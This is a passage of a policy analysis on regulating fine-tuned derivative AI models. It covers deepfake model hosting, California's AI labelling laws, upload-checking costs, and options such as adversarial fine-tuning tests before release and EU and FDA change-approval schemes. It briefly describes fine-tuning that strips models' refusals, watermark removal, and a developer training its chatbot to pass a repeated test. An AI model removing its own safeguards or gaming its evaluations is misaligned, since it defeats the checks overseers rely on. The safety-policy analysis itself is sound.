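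The same team examined 15,349 variants of two popular image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. On Civitai, 18% were deepfake models, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's stricter policy may explain part of the gap. But Civitai attracts people who make images, and the team counted only adapters there, so the gap can't be attributed to the policy alone.

A ban achieves little if the host doesn't enforce it. Civitai lets users offer payment for models and images they want. It banned paid requests for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that such requests persisted. Civitai's notice about depicting real people appeared on 86% of the non-explicit deepfake requests in their data but on only 58% of the explicit ones, where it mattered most. (There were just 24 explicit requests,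 so the second figure is rough.)

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Civitai lost the ability to take card payments the same month, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. A payment company can threaten a host's income without proving in court that the host broke a law.

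Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models because of the ban, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, cited by 404 Media. Users then organised to save them, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them, so the archivists built a website where people could look up a deleted model and get a link to the copy.

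On these figures, about one in ten deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share is probably higher, since the reporter could count only copies that the archivists had listed, and people were still uploading more. The ban probably made deepfake models much harder for casual users to find, but a determined user only had to visit one more website.

CivArchive kept some banned models available too. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 models there that advertised what they classed as harmful uses, and Civitai had already removed 997 of them (12%). Their abstract wrongly applies the 12% to all 23,947 such models in the study. The larger total is a broad count, because it includes models for any use that at least one of the seven hubs restricts. Almost three-quarters of the models were for sexualised poses, which most of the hubs allow.

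Civitai had also tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, before the ban on real people. Nearly four-fifths of the models in the study that reached CivArchive in April arrived on 24 April. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have changed platforms, but archivists copying models in bulk would fit the timing better. New uploads to Civitai of the kind studied hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

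Some activity may have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that sharing of deepfake tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have caused the rise. Civitai's withdrawal from the United Kingdom in late July may also have contributed.

In spring 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, and a major deepfake site closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines activity on three other forums, using sections for other pornography to estimate how active the deepfake sections would have been without these events. Deepfake activity stayed at or above that level on all three, although on one it had begun to rise beforehand. These forums share pictures, not model weights, and the researchers found no sign that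 they were taking material down. The result is good evidence against relying on a new law and the closure of one site, but the study didn't test what would happen if every host enforced the same rule.

### California's rule for hosts

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires a hidden label, called a latent disclosure, in images, video and audio that an AI system creates or alters. The label, which software can read, records who made the system, which version it was and when it produced the file. The maker must also provide a free tool for reading the label, or direct people to someone else's. The Act doesn't require labels in text, so it doesn't affect the clinic's letter-sorter or a health chatbot that only writes.

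The Act originally covered only makers of systems with more than a million monthly users. Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000), which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold immediately. The enacted text applies the duties to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California (CalMatters, 2026). A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and uploads the full weights to a public hub seems to fit that description.

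From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits hosting platforms from knowingly making available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. A hosting platform is a website or app that offers a system's source code or weights for download, whether or not it charges. There is no minimum size, so a university's download page could count.

The two laws have a much larger effect together than either has alone. With the threshold, hosts would have had to worry only about the systems of a few large companies. Now the rule can apply to almost any uploaded image, video or audio model, though a host's duties for each one are less clear.

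#### Can a file of weights label a picture?

Separate software often adds the label after the model has made the picture. Content Credentials, a common form of label, record a file's origin and are tied to the file's exact contents by a digital signature, which model weights alone can't create. Developers can train some watermarks (hidden patterns in the image itself) into the weights, but later fine-tuning may remove them. About 95% of the models that Wang and colleagues found were adapters, which can't produce a picture without their base model, and the Act doesn't specify whether an adapter counts as a system.

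Makers often leave out optional safeguards, or tell users how to remove them. Wang and colleagues found only 45 full models that came with a standard filter for harmful images, and eight of those included instructions for switching it off. Labelling software supplied as a separate component would be just as easy to leave out.

#### What is technically feasible?

The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The Build, a blog that analysed a draft of SB 1000 in August, argued that no open-weight model can meet this standard, because anyone with the weights can remove the labelling step. Even without the weights, people can strip many watermarks by taking a screenshot or compressing the file, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

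The enacted text requires a label only "to the extent it is technically feasible". If courts read those words leniently, makers of open-weight models may have to do little more than include labelling software with the weights. A strict reading could make it illegal to host most open image models for Californians. It will be unclear which reading applies until a court or the Attorney General interprets the phrase.

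#### What does a host have to know?

A host breaks the rule only if it acts "knowingly". This protects a site that has never examined a model, unless a court decides that it deliberately avoided finding out. It also gives hosts a reason not to test uploads, because testing would show them which ones lack labels. In practice, the rule may work like a takedown system, in which a host acts once somebody sends it convincing evidence.

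The penalty under the Act is $5,000 per violation. For makers and large online platforms, each day counts as a separate violation, but that provision doesn't list model hosts. If each model counts as one violation, a hub that knowingly left 100 unlabelled models online would owe $500,000.

### The dispute over open-source licences

Much of the argument about SB 1000 concerned what a developer must do when someone else removes the labels from its system. The original Act required the developer to revoke that person's licence. A June 2026 draft kept this idea and set a 72-hour limit.

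GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, objected in a joint letter with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. Open-source licences are normally perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on a project without fear of losing permission. The coalition argued that developers should only have to document good practice for users. It also pointed out that the Act already applied directly to people who modify and deploy a system.

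Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free software nonprofit, arguing that the widely used AI systems aren't free software and that the coalition hadn't named one whose release the law would prevent. Permissive licences such as MIT also let people add terms when they pass software on. The GPL, a stricter licence, ends automatically for anyone who breaks its conditions.

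Kühn was right to ask for an example. But the argument is strongest for large companies' products, and the bill also removed the threshold that had kept volunteers out. Many volunteers publish weights under MIT or Apache 2.0. They could add a termination clause to future releases, but the clause wouldn't withdraw the permission people already have.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, supported Kühn's analysis. Its *Statement of Support for SB 1000 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2026) calls licence termination the only tool for stopping a licensee who has removed the labels. This is an overstatement, because without the user threshold, a licensee who publishes a modified system can also be a covered maker, and the state can seek penalties directly. The letter also does not account for AB 853's rule for model hosts. WITNESS's better point is that labels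 are often lost after release, when a licensee removes them or another service reprocesses the file.

Under the enacted version, a developer that knows an identifiable licensee has modified the developer's system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to either end the licence or send a notice. Most of the commentary describes drafts that didn't give developers this choice. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to either fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back. If the licensee fails to do either, or doesn't report back, the developer must tell the Attorney General. Developers don't have to monitor their licensees.

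Suppose Black Forest Labs learned on a Monday morning that a startup's version of Flux had lost its labels. It would have until Thursday morning to send a notice, and the startup would then have until the next Monday morning to act. Flux's licence could stay irrevocable, because the duty to stop would come from the Act. This answers the coalition's main objection, and the licensee would still face a consequence, as WITNESS wanted. The process can't reach an uploader whom the developer can't identify.

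### What would it cost to check every upload?

Hugging Face gains roughly 900,000 public models a year, or about 2,500 a day. The true number of uploads is higher, because this figure excludes private models, new versions of existing models and deleted models. The table shows what different checks would cost at that rate if an AI model reads 2,000 tokens per page at $3 per million tokens and a human reviewer spends five minutes per page at $30 an hour.

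| Check | Cost per upload | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model reads the model page | $0.006 | $5,400 |
| A person reads the model page | $2.50 | $2.25 million |
| Automated safety test, compute only | About $20 | $18 million |
| Automated safety test with an engineer's hour | $120 | $108 million |

If each automated test took an hour on one H100 chip, the hub would need about 100 chips running day and night. The estimate treats every upload as a small chat model. Many uploads are speech or image models that need different tests, some are too large for one chip, and others won't run at all. An engineer may spend longer getting an unfamiliar model to run than testing it.

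Reading a model's page is thousands of times cheaper than running the model, but it finds only what the maker reveals. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify image models by their pages, and it found about 94% of the harmful uses that human reviewers identified in a sample. About 88% of its labels were right. The team had found the models by searching for words such as "nudify", so most of them advertised a use that at least one hub restricts.

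The same kind of check would do worse on ordinary uploads. Suppose 1% of the 2,500 daily uploads break a hub's rules, and the check catches 94% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would find 23 or 24 of the 25 bad models and wrongly flag about 124 harmless ones, so more than four-fifths of the flags would be mistakes. Reviewing every flag for ten minutes would take about 25 hours of staff time for each day's uploads, and the process would still miss a deepfake model called "Test model".

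Checking for California's labels should be cheaper. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, about 4% of Hugging Face's models generated images from text. If that share still holds, Hugging Face gets about 37,500 such models a year, or 100 a day. Generating a few images with each model and checking them for a label might take ten minutes on an H100, which would cost about $34,000 a year in total at Together AI's price. Checking video and audio models would add to this cost.

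For an adapter, the hub would also have to load the right base model. Of the models that Wang and colleagues found, 92% named their base model, so software could usually make the match. The harder problem is that the result would depend on the software used for the test. If the hub's own program adds labels, every model passes, and if it doesn't, nearly every model without a built-in watermark fails. The hub would need guidance from the state before it could use the test to judge compliance.

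### How might hosts respond?

The Build predicted that hosts' lawyers would prefer filters, geoblocking (refusing visitors from a particular place) or a signed statement from each uploader to carefully reviewing every model. Hosts could also restrict who may download a model (gating) or remove its page (delisting).

| Response | Cost to the host | Main weakness | Effect on makers |
|---|---|---|---|
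| Statement from the uploader | Very low | People can sign without testing | A few minutes of work, and perhaps legal risk |
| Automated test | From under a cent to about $20 per upload | Wrong results and staff time to review them | Delay and some mistaken rejections |
| Gating | Low | People can pass copies on | Fewer downloads |
| Geoblocking | Low | Visitors can disguise their location | No users in the blocked place |
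| Delisting | Low for each model | Others can upload it again under a new name | Loss of the page, its links and its audience |

A signed statement from uploaders is the most likely first step, because it costs almost nothing and gives the host something to show a regulator. It would help if it prompted careless uploaders to add the labelling software. But many uploaders already publish derivatives under the wrong licence, so a host should expect many false statements from people who mean no harm.

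If a model is gated, so that users must log in and accept terms before they download it, its developer may learn who they are. More of them then become "identifiable" licensees, and the developer may have to send a notice if it finds out that one of them has removed the labels. A developer who wants to avoid that duty has a reason to leave the download open to everyone.

Civitai has already geoblocked the United Kingdom over the Online Safety Act, which requires sites with user-generated content to assess the risk of illegal material and, in some cases, to check visitors' ages. It blocked British users at the end of 24 July 2025 and told them that the legal and financial burden was too great for a team of its size. Ghosh and colleagues report that the site had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in late 2024 but had raised just over $5 million in venture funding.

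Civitai was explaining its own decision, so its account of the burden isn't neutral evidence. But it gave up a whole country's users, which suggests the burden was real. The British law requires much more than labels, so Civitai's response doesn't show how hosts will respond to California's. Blocking California would probably also hurt a hub more than blocking Britain, because so many AI developers work in California.

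Other hosts complied, at least in part. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) describes how Ofcom, the British regulator, acted against file-sharing services that people could use to spread child sexual abuse material. Several introduced hash-matching, which finds exact or near copies of known images, while others blocked British visitors. Hash-matching works well for known images but is much less useful for model derivatives, because each fine-tune is a new file.

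Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should match what each party knows and controls. A hub controls its pages and downloads, so it can require a completed form and act on a well-founded complaint, but it usually knows little about how a maker trained a model. If a future law barred hubs from hosting derivatives without a safety assessment, a hub could easily check that each page linked to one, but it would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the assessment was honest.

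### Who would gain?

Curated catalogues are likely to gain from strict rules for hosts because they offer far fewer models, deal with known suppliers and can require labels or test results by contract. California's definition of a hosting platform covers only those that offer downloads, so a cloud service that runs models on its own servers is not covered, though it could still have duties as the maker of a system.

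The same definition may favour less careful services. Wang and colleagues found that Runware, a company that runs image models for paying customers, offered 3,928 of the models in their study. If a hub removed one of these models to comply with AB 853, its users might just move to a company that runs the same model without offering a download.

Large AI companies gain in a different way, because SB 1000 extends to smaller competitors the duty to label output that already applied to companies with more than a million users. Fixed costs also favour large hubs, as they do large makers. If a reliable label test cost $100,000 to build, a hub with 900,000 uploads a year would pay 11 cents per upload in the first year, while a university site with 500 would pay $200.

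These are predictions, since the hosting rule hasn't taken effect. The companies that oppose strict duties also have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on people uploading models freely, and a cloud company benefits when customers choose models from its catalogue.

Supporters of a common rule can reasonably argue that it would reduce displacement. When Civitai alone banned models of real people, users could move them to Hugging Face, which did not have to ban them. If both had to remove the same models, the more careful host would no longer lose visitors to the other. CivArchive depends on Hugging Face for much of its storage, and only 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 archived files that Wang and colleagues traced there. Enforcement at Hugging Face could therefore break many of the archive's links, although the account holders could move the files to a foreign host beyond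 California's jurisdiction.

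## Could fewer assessments give the same protection?

Some derivatives need far more testing than others. A hobbyist fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on fantasy dialogue and uploads it as a free role-play partner. The startup with the health chatbot releases a new version every two months. Someone else trains a highly capable open-weight model on specialist biology and publishes the weights. A single standard assessment for all three would waste the hobbyist's time and might still be too weak for the biology model.

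### Who should have the duty?

Williams and colleagues describe three options for governments: regulate downstream modifiers directly, require upstream developers to reduce the risk of modification, or make no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and liability for harm. Their article covers the EU and the UK, and they assume that upstream developers will face regulation in any case.

Direct regulation would let a regulator act against the person who made a model dangerous, without waiting for the upstream developer. Regulators would learn who modifies models and how, even from a light duty such as registration. But direct regulation would bring thousands of small makers under the rules, and some would give up while others would ignore the law. Williams and colleagues also worry that the quality of safety work would fall if many people without the expertise had to do it.

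Upstream developers are fewer and richer than the developers who modify their models. They can test how their models behave after modification, allow a safety margin for those changes when assessing a model, and tell modifiers what to avoid. Other measures, such as screening customers and monitoring their fine-tuning, are impractical once the weights are public. If the law barred only upstream developers from training on certain data, a developer could evade it by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune on that data. Strict upstream rules might also lead developers to forbid modification, which would hurt startups.

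Guidance is cheap, and a government can use it to try out a requirement before making it compulsory, but many modifiers would ignore it. Liability adds few costs for careful modifiers because it applies only after harm has occurred. However, an injured person may struggle to prove that a modifier was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance. Any rules for upstream developers should then cover the risks of modification, and governments should watch for real harm from modified models before they regulate modifiers. Any rules for modifiers should apply only to people who modify a model that is itself regulated. These people would have duties if they knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or if there was another reason to believe that their change could have created an unacceptable risk. That reason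 could be a warning from the upstream developer, a large increase in the model's ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute.

These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable. They might show this by demonstrating that the new model stays within the limits of the upstream developer's safety case, the documented argument that the original model is safe enough.

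The criteria work much better for deliberate removal of safeguards than for accidental damage to them. A startup that runs no refusal tests doesn't know that its fine-tune has weakened the model's refusals, so it might have no duties. A competitor that tests its model and finds the same damage would have to register if it released the model anyway. The rule could therefore discourage testing unless it also required a basic check.

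### Worst-case testing before release

An upstream developer can run one set of tests that is relevant to every later derivative, by changing the model as a hostile modifier might and measuring how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released with open weights in August 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

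This kind of test doesn't depend on the model keeping its refusals. Suppose experts remove a model's refusals, train it on biology and find that it still can't give meaningful help with a biological weapon. It then no longer matters much, for that risk, whether a hobbyist's role-play data weakens the refusals.

The cost per derivative can also be low. Qwen gains about 71,000 derivatives a year, so if Alibaba spent $5 million a year on worst-case tests, it would pay about $70 per derivative. That is less than the $120 automated check, and the modifiers would pay none of it.

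Few developers seem to run such tests, or at least to report them. When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues published their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* in March 2026, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Both companies may have run tests privately, but a modifier can't rely on unpublished results.

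EU policy encourages more of this testing. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk agree to test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning. When they test for dangerous abilities, they must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They send their reports to the EU's AI Office, so a startup that fine-tunes one of these models may never see the full results.

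OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that people could already use, and Özcan and colleagues criticise this baseline because it can shift. If developers may release any model that isn't much more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, one careless release lowers the standard for everyone. The comparison makes some sense for a single developer, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But it doesn't show that the existing level of danger is acceptable.

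Developers also have to repeat the tests for each new generation of models. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Abilities that developers of closed models now guard with filters and monitoring could therefore be in freely downloadable weights within a year. A reassuring result for an old model can also become outdated as people find better ways to train it.

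Nobody can test every possible modification. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning test can vary in its learning rate, length and training method, and that researchers don't yet know which combinations are necessary. If a team fails to make a model dangerous, the model may be safe, or the team may not have been skilled enough.

A staged release can provide more evidence. The developer first keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders fine-tune the model there. The developer can then see what they use the model for, test the results and withdraw the model if necessary. The delay hurts startups that need to run the model on their own hardware, and a patient attacker can wait for the weights.

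### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

If a worst-case test shows that people could make a model dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights or try to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. For example, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that the model never learns it, or train the finished model to forget the material and resist relearning it.

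Filtering has the better record. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. In one, by O'Brien and others, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, and the model withstood relatively long attempts to teach it the material later. But tests of another filter on gpt-oss found it ineffective. O'Brien's filter also removed many harmless documents, so a university building a biology tutor might have to start from a worse model.

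Safeguards that developers add after pre-training have been less durable. Their designers often report strong resistance to fine-tuning, but independent tests have found much less. The more durable methods tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful modification more difficult.

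Neither approach does much to prevent the accidental loss of refusals. Filtering seems to work for removing a whole field of science, but not for shaping a tendency such as refusing harmful requests. It may also be unsuitable for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. As of 2026, these methods can add some protection against biological misuse, but they are too unreliable to replace a worst-case test.

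### Testing only what changed

Developers who modify a model have much less to test if they can rely on earlier results. The European Commission's Code of Practice has detailed rules for this, but they cover only models with systemic risk. Under these rules, a developer can skip some work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

To serve as a reference, a model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment and had its report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore be a reference without having had a full assessment under the Code.

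The new model then has to pass a comparison with the reference:

- The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that it could expect to raise the risk materially.

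The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. For a risk where the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to get independent evaluators to test it before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly update of its report and doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety work, the latter according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

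The developer still has to identify the risks, run the quick tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework with a section on such comparisons, which could save smaller companies some drafting (METR, 2025).

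This system suits a company that updates its own model. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen has the weights but probably not the original developer's training data or full test results. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know enough about another firm's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment.

Lower test scores can also be misleading. Fine-tuning often reduces general ability, so many derivatives might pass a comparison of abilities even if they had become more willing to answer harmful requests. Weaker safeguards would disqualify them only if the developer knew about the change. Adding a refusal test to the quick tests would make such changes much harder to miss.

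Hacker and Holweg propose a simpler system of joint testing for general-purpose models. Testers would run the same tests on the base model and then the modified model, and analyse the differences. To keep base models available for testing, upstream developers could deposit original versions in a voluntary repository. If a developer didn't deposit a model, a new law could let courts presume that a fault came from the base model unless the developer proved otherwise.

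Hacker and Holweg would also match the amount of work to the change. A modifier would have to evaluate the risks of a substantial modification before release, but a minor one would need only an internal analysis of the consequences and some documentation. They generally count small adjustments with limited data as minor. They count training on biased or risky data, reinforcement learning from feedback, and removing safeguards by changing the weights as substantial.

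Sorting changes by method is quick but can be wrong. For example, a short run of feedback training might only make a chatbot more polite. Hacker and Holweg would treat a minor adjustment as substantial if analysis revealed a major risk, but an analysis without tests could miss accidental damage to the model's ability to refuse harmful requests.

Joint testing would save money mainly by letting modifiers share tests. Suppose 1,000 modifiers fine-tune the same model. If the upstream developer publishes comparable scores for the base model, each modifier avoids an extra run that costs about $20, saving $20,000 in total. If the developer also publishes a ready-made test, each modifier could avoid most of the $4,000 set-up cost, saving up to $4 million in total. Williams and colleagues recommend that upstream developers provide or suggest tests for modified models.

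A comparison with the base model can't find a fault that both models share. The health chatbot's base model might often give the wrong dose for a child without anyone having noticed, because that model wasn't a medical product. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes, joint testing will show no change. The startup therefore has to check whether the chatbot's answers are correct, as well as whether fine-tuning changed them.

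Assessors also need to know which base model to use as the reference. Makers don't always record it, but Casper and colleagues describe methods that can reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone. A host or regulator could use these methods to find the base model of an undocumented derivative.

### Changes approved in advance

A company that often retrains its product could ask a regulator to approve a series of changes at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022. In its application for the device, the manufacturer includes a plan that describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application,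 as long as it follows the plan.

Williams and colleagues also draw comparisons with the regulation of altered drugs and modified aircraft. The FDA's plans are a closer match, because the agency's guidance specifically covers AI software that manufacturers retrain.

Suppose the FDA has authorised the startup's health chatbot as a medical device. A much simplified plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it contains |
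|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining the adapter on new conversations with adults about conditions the chatbot already covers, using the same base model |
| Tests | 250 medical questions, with clinicians grading the answers, and 1,050 harmful requests |
| Pass marks | At least 230 acceptable medical answers and no statistically significant fall in refusals from the first authorised version |
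| If a version fails | The startup doesn't release it |
| Changes that need a new application | A different base model, advice about children or additional conditions |

If the first version gives acceptable answers 95% of the time, an equally good new version has about a 98% chance of giving at least 230 acceptable answers. A version whose true rate has fallen to 88% has about a 3% chance. The pass mark stays the same for every release. If the startup instead allowed each version to be three points worse than the last, six releases could reduce the rate by 18 points without any of them failing.

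With six releases a year, the startup has a new version ready about every 61 days. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary clearance application within 90 days of review time, so one version could still be under review when the next was ready. The plan avoids those waits and the extra applications, but the startup would still have to test each release, at a cost of about $8,000 per release, or $48,000 a year.

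A change plan doesn't require anyone to predict how much fine-tuning will change the model, because the regulator approves the test and the pass marks, and the manufacturer runs that test on each new version. The EU has a similar exception for changes to a high-risk system that were planned in its first conformity assessment.

The test in the plan can still miss faults that nobody anticipated. The startup may also train its model to pass the test, especially if the questions are the same each time. Having clinicians write 250 new questions would cost about $6,300. The method works only where a regulator already approves the product. No regulator approves role-play models, so setting up an authority to pre-approve changes to them would create far more work than it saved.

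### Duties that depend on use

Another option is to require testing when someone uses a model for a sensitive purpose, whether or not they have modified it. Much of the EU's high-risk regime works this way. Hacker and Holweg argue that duties should increase with the extent of the modification and with the probability and likely severity of harm. They say mental-health advice needs much more scrutiny than a humorous birthday poem, even if essentially the same technology produces both.

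This approach treats products with similar risks alike. Suppose a rival builds a health chatbot from the same base model, using only prompts and retrieved documents. The rival hasn't made a derivative, so a rule for derivatives wouldn't apply, even if its chatbot gave wrong doses more often than the startup's. A duty based on medical use would cover both products. It would also leave out the 34 versions that the startup trains each year but never releases.

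The duty to assess a model can also move to someone better able to pay for it. If a company puts the hobbyist's role-play model into a companion app for teenagers, the company knows who its users are, earns money from them, and can test for problems such as dangerous replies to a user who mentions suicide. Testing is harder if the hobbyist has recorded nothing about the base model or the training data, so some basic documentation is still useful.

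There is limited evidence on whether duties tied to specific uses prevent harm from language models. The EU's duties for listed high-risk uses haven't taken effect yet. Regulators have much longer experience with medical devices, but most of those devices do a narrow job, unlike a chatbot, which patients can ask anything.

People who plan to misuse a model won't say so. The person who publishes the biology model could present it as a research assistant, and research isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. General chatbots are also hard to classify, because a provider can exclude medical advice in its terms and patients may still ask for it. If the duty depends only on the stated purpose, a provider can avoid it without changing how people use the model.

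### Exemptions and safe harbours

An exemption removes a duty from a group, such as small companies or volunteers. A safe harbour protects people from penalties or lawsuits if they meet certain conditions.

Company size is a convenient basis for an exemption because a company can easily show its revenue or number of staff, but a small company can still make a dangerous model. A two-person startup that published the biology fine-tune, for example, would be exempt. California and New York already base their heaviest duties on revenue, and the EU Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

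Hacker and Holweg prefer lighter duties for small firms that mainly customise existing models. These firms would consider the possible consequences of their changes, follow a code of conduct and document their work with templates. Most startups could manage this, but filling in a template doesn't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

Legal uncertainty is a good reason to consider safe harbours. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that legislators, agencies and courts have interpreted reasonable care in very different ways. This uncertainty is harder on open developers than closed ones, because open developers can't control what others do with their weights. A safe harbour could specify exactly what they had to do. In comments to the US government, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) discussed a safe harbour based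 on certification and testing for open models.

A safe harbour for derivative models might require the maker to name the base model, describe the training data, run a free standard test and publish the scores. In return, courts would presume that the maker had taken reasonable care. That presumption might make it harder for an injured patient to win compensation, so a medical product should have to meet stricter conditions. Hobbyists may not be interested, since few people would sue someone who gives away a role-play model and has little money.

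Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of the summer's open letter argue that openness can improve safety, because many researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model and defenders get tools comparable to those of attackers. The research on derivatives supports part of this argument, since Han and Takahashi had to download other people's fine-tunes to test them. But few people download most derivatives, so outsiders are unlikely to examine them. The argument is therefore stronger for releasing popular base models than for exempting every derivative from testing.

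The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes a different kind of safe harbour. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, only companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule would get this protection. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

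The proposal could give small developers more American base models that outsiders had tested, though it would not exempt those developers from safety duties. How much the tests revealed about derivatives would depend on whether the evaluators fine-tuned the models. There is also a conflict of interest to manage, because a company that must publish on schedule to keep its legal protection would benefit from a lenient evaluator.

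### Three models compared

The table shows how each alternative would deal with the role-play model, the health chatbot and the biology fine-tune. It lists exemptions and safe harbours separately because they have different effects.

| Alternative | Role-play model | Health chatbot | Biology fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing upstream | No work for the hobbyist | Doesn't check medical answers | Can reveal the danger before the base model's release |
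| Safeguards that survive fine-tuning | No work for the hobbyist | Don't check medical answers | May make the model harder to create |
| Testing only what changed | A cheap test if shared tools exist | Finds new faults but misses inherited ones | Works if the maker runs biology tests and acts on them |
| Changes approved in advance | Not relevant | Allows regular updates within set limits | Not relevant without a regulator that approves the model |
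| Duties based on use | None for a free hobby project | Require tests of medical answers | Probably miss it |
| Exemption for small makers | Spares it | Spares it, even if it is unsafe | Spares it, even if it is dangerous |
| Safe harbour with conditions | Optional | Rewards testing | Helps only if an honest maker has to test for biological risk |

How much rules for modifiers would help with the biology fine-tune depends largely on who made it. A university group might heed a warning from the upstream developer, test the model and keep the weights private if the results were bad. Williams and colleagues' suggested criteria would probably cover this group if the base model was regulated, because the warning would give it a reason to suspect an unacceptable risk. Someone who wanted to cause harm would ignore the rules, which can't get the base model's weights back once they are public. The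 upstream developer has the best chance of stopping that person, by testing the base model and withholding the weights if it could become too dangerous.

Upstream testing could also exempt harmless biology models from review. If experts train a base model on virology and it remains far from dangerous, a derivative that identifies garden plants doesn't need a special review. Without that result, a cautious regulator might review every biology derivative. If 1% of the roughly 100,000 derivatives published each year involved biology, that would be 1,000 reviews a year.

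The same upstream test would do little to protect the health chatbot's patients, who are more likely to be harmed by a wrong dose than by a biological attack. A duty based on medical use addresses that risk directly, whether the fault comes from the base model or the fine-tuning. A change plan can then speed up later releases.

Most of the alternatives require little or nothing from the hobbyist. The exception is a compulsory test of what fine-tuning changed, which a hobbyist could probably afford only if a free ready-made version were available. The test might show that the model refuses fewer requests. Some role-play users would welcome that, but a company that wanted to put the model in an app for teenagers would need to know about it.
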